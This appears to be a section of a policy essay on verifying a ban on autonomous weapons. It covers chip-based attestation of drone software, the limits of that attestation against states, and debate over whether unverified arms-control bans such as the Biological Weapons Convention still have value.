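Methods for proving what software a known computer is running are more likely to transfer to autonomous weapons. A chip can block software that lacks a valid digital signature from starting, and can sign a statement of which software it has loaded, a process called attestation. If a drone added this statement to its sealed record, inspectors could tell whether the model that selected a target was the version the state had tested and reviewed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the authenticity of model evaluations among its goals, and weapons reviewers need the same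 assurance about test scores. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) addresses verifiable neural networks for small, cheap computers.

Commercial attestation systems mainly protect cloud customers from each other, rather than preventing tampering by an army that can take its own drones apart in a workshop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access as substantial but narrowing. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that inspectors still have to trust the chip's maker and whoever verifies the attestations. Russia may not trust a chip from an American company, and the same problem could arise with the glass boxes. Attestation also identifies a model but doesn't measure how often it is wrong.

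Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably reveal small deployments, because few people need to know about them. That is probably true of a secret trial, but if an army routinely used autonomous drones, thousands of soldiers, mechanics and suppliers might know. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws requiring soldiers and citizens to report violations.

### Whether an unverifiable ban is worthless

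Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, says he favours arms control only if it is "meaningful and enforceable", and he does not see how a system for controlling lethal autonomy could meet that standard (*Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, 2026). The worry is that honest states would give up a useful weapon while cheats kept it. Altmann shares this worry and adds that fear of cheating could lead honest states to cheat too.

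Gubrud and Altmann reply that some bans work without any compliance measures. States regularly respect the bans on bullets that expand in the body, on weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, and on blinding lasers. Much of the rest of the law of war also depends on training, discipline and the fear of punishment or retaliation. Soldiers often break the rule against attacking civilians, but few people think the rule is worthless.

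States often accept arms control rules without inspection. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States adopted 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These figures come from a two-day research event and do not show that unverified agreements work. Tefera and colleagues consider such agreements fragile.

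The best evidence for the sceptics is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. The unverified bans that Gubrud and Altmann cite are weak evidence against the sceptics' view, because armies lost little by accepting those bans and would lose much more by giving up autonomous drones.

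How much checking a ban needs depends on what a country could gain by cheating. *AI Verification* (2021) quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who considered verification effective if it detected militarily significant violations in time to stop the other side from benefiting. By this standard, verification need not detect every violation. A secret swarm that could destroy a country's missile launchers in one morning would leave no time to respond, so a ban on such swarms would need strict inspections beforehand. A few drones that target lorries would not decide a war, and an army that used thousands would leave wreckage for its enemy to study. Investigating incidents afterwards may therefore be enough for a ban on small autonomous weapons that target people, although it would come too late for the first victims. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and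 Lamberth likewise think that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that arms control may be possible in specific cases.

Even an unverified ban would have some effect. Arms makers could not openly advertise the forbidden weapons, and lawyers conducting Article 36 reviews would have a clear reason to reject them. But these pressures are strongest in countries with independent courts and a free press, so a ban would probably restrain Norway more than Russia. This uneven effect is a good reason to combine a ban with whatever checks states will accept.

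Better verification would not guarantee agreement. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999, partly because of doubts about detecting violations. The National Academies later published two studies of the technical issues, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty. Altmann notes that opponents of arms control have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext. He adds that states could try sealed records before there is a treaty, while a trusted intermediary holds the hashes of those records. A government falsely accused of an autonomous attack could then open its record to defend itself.
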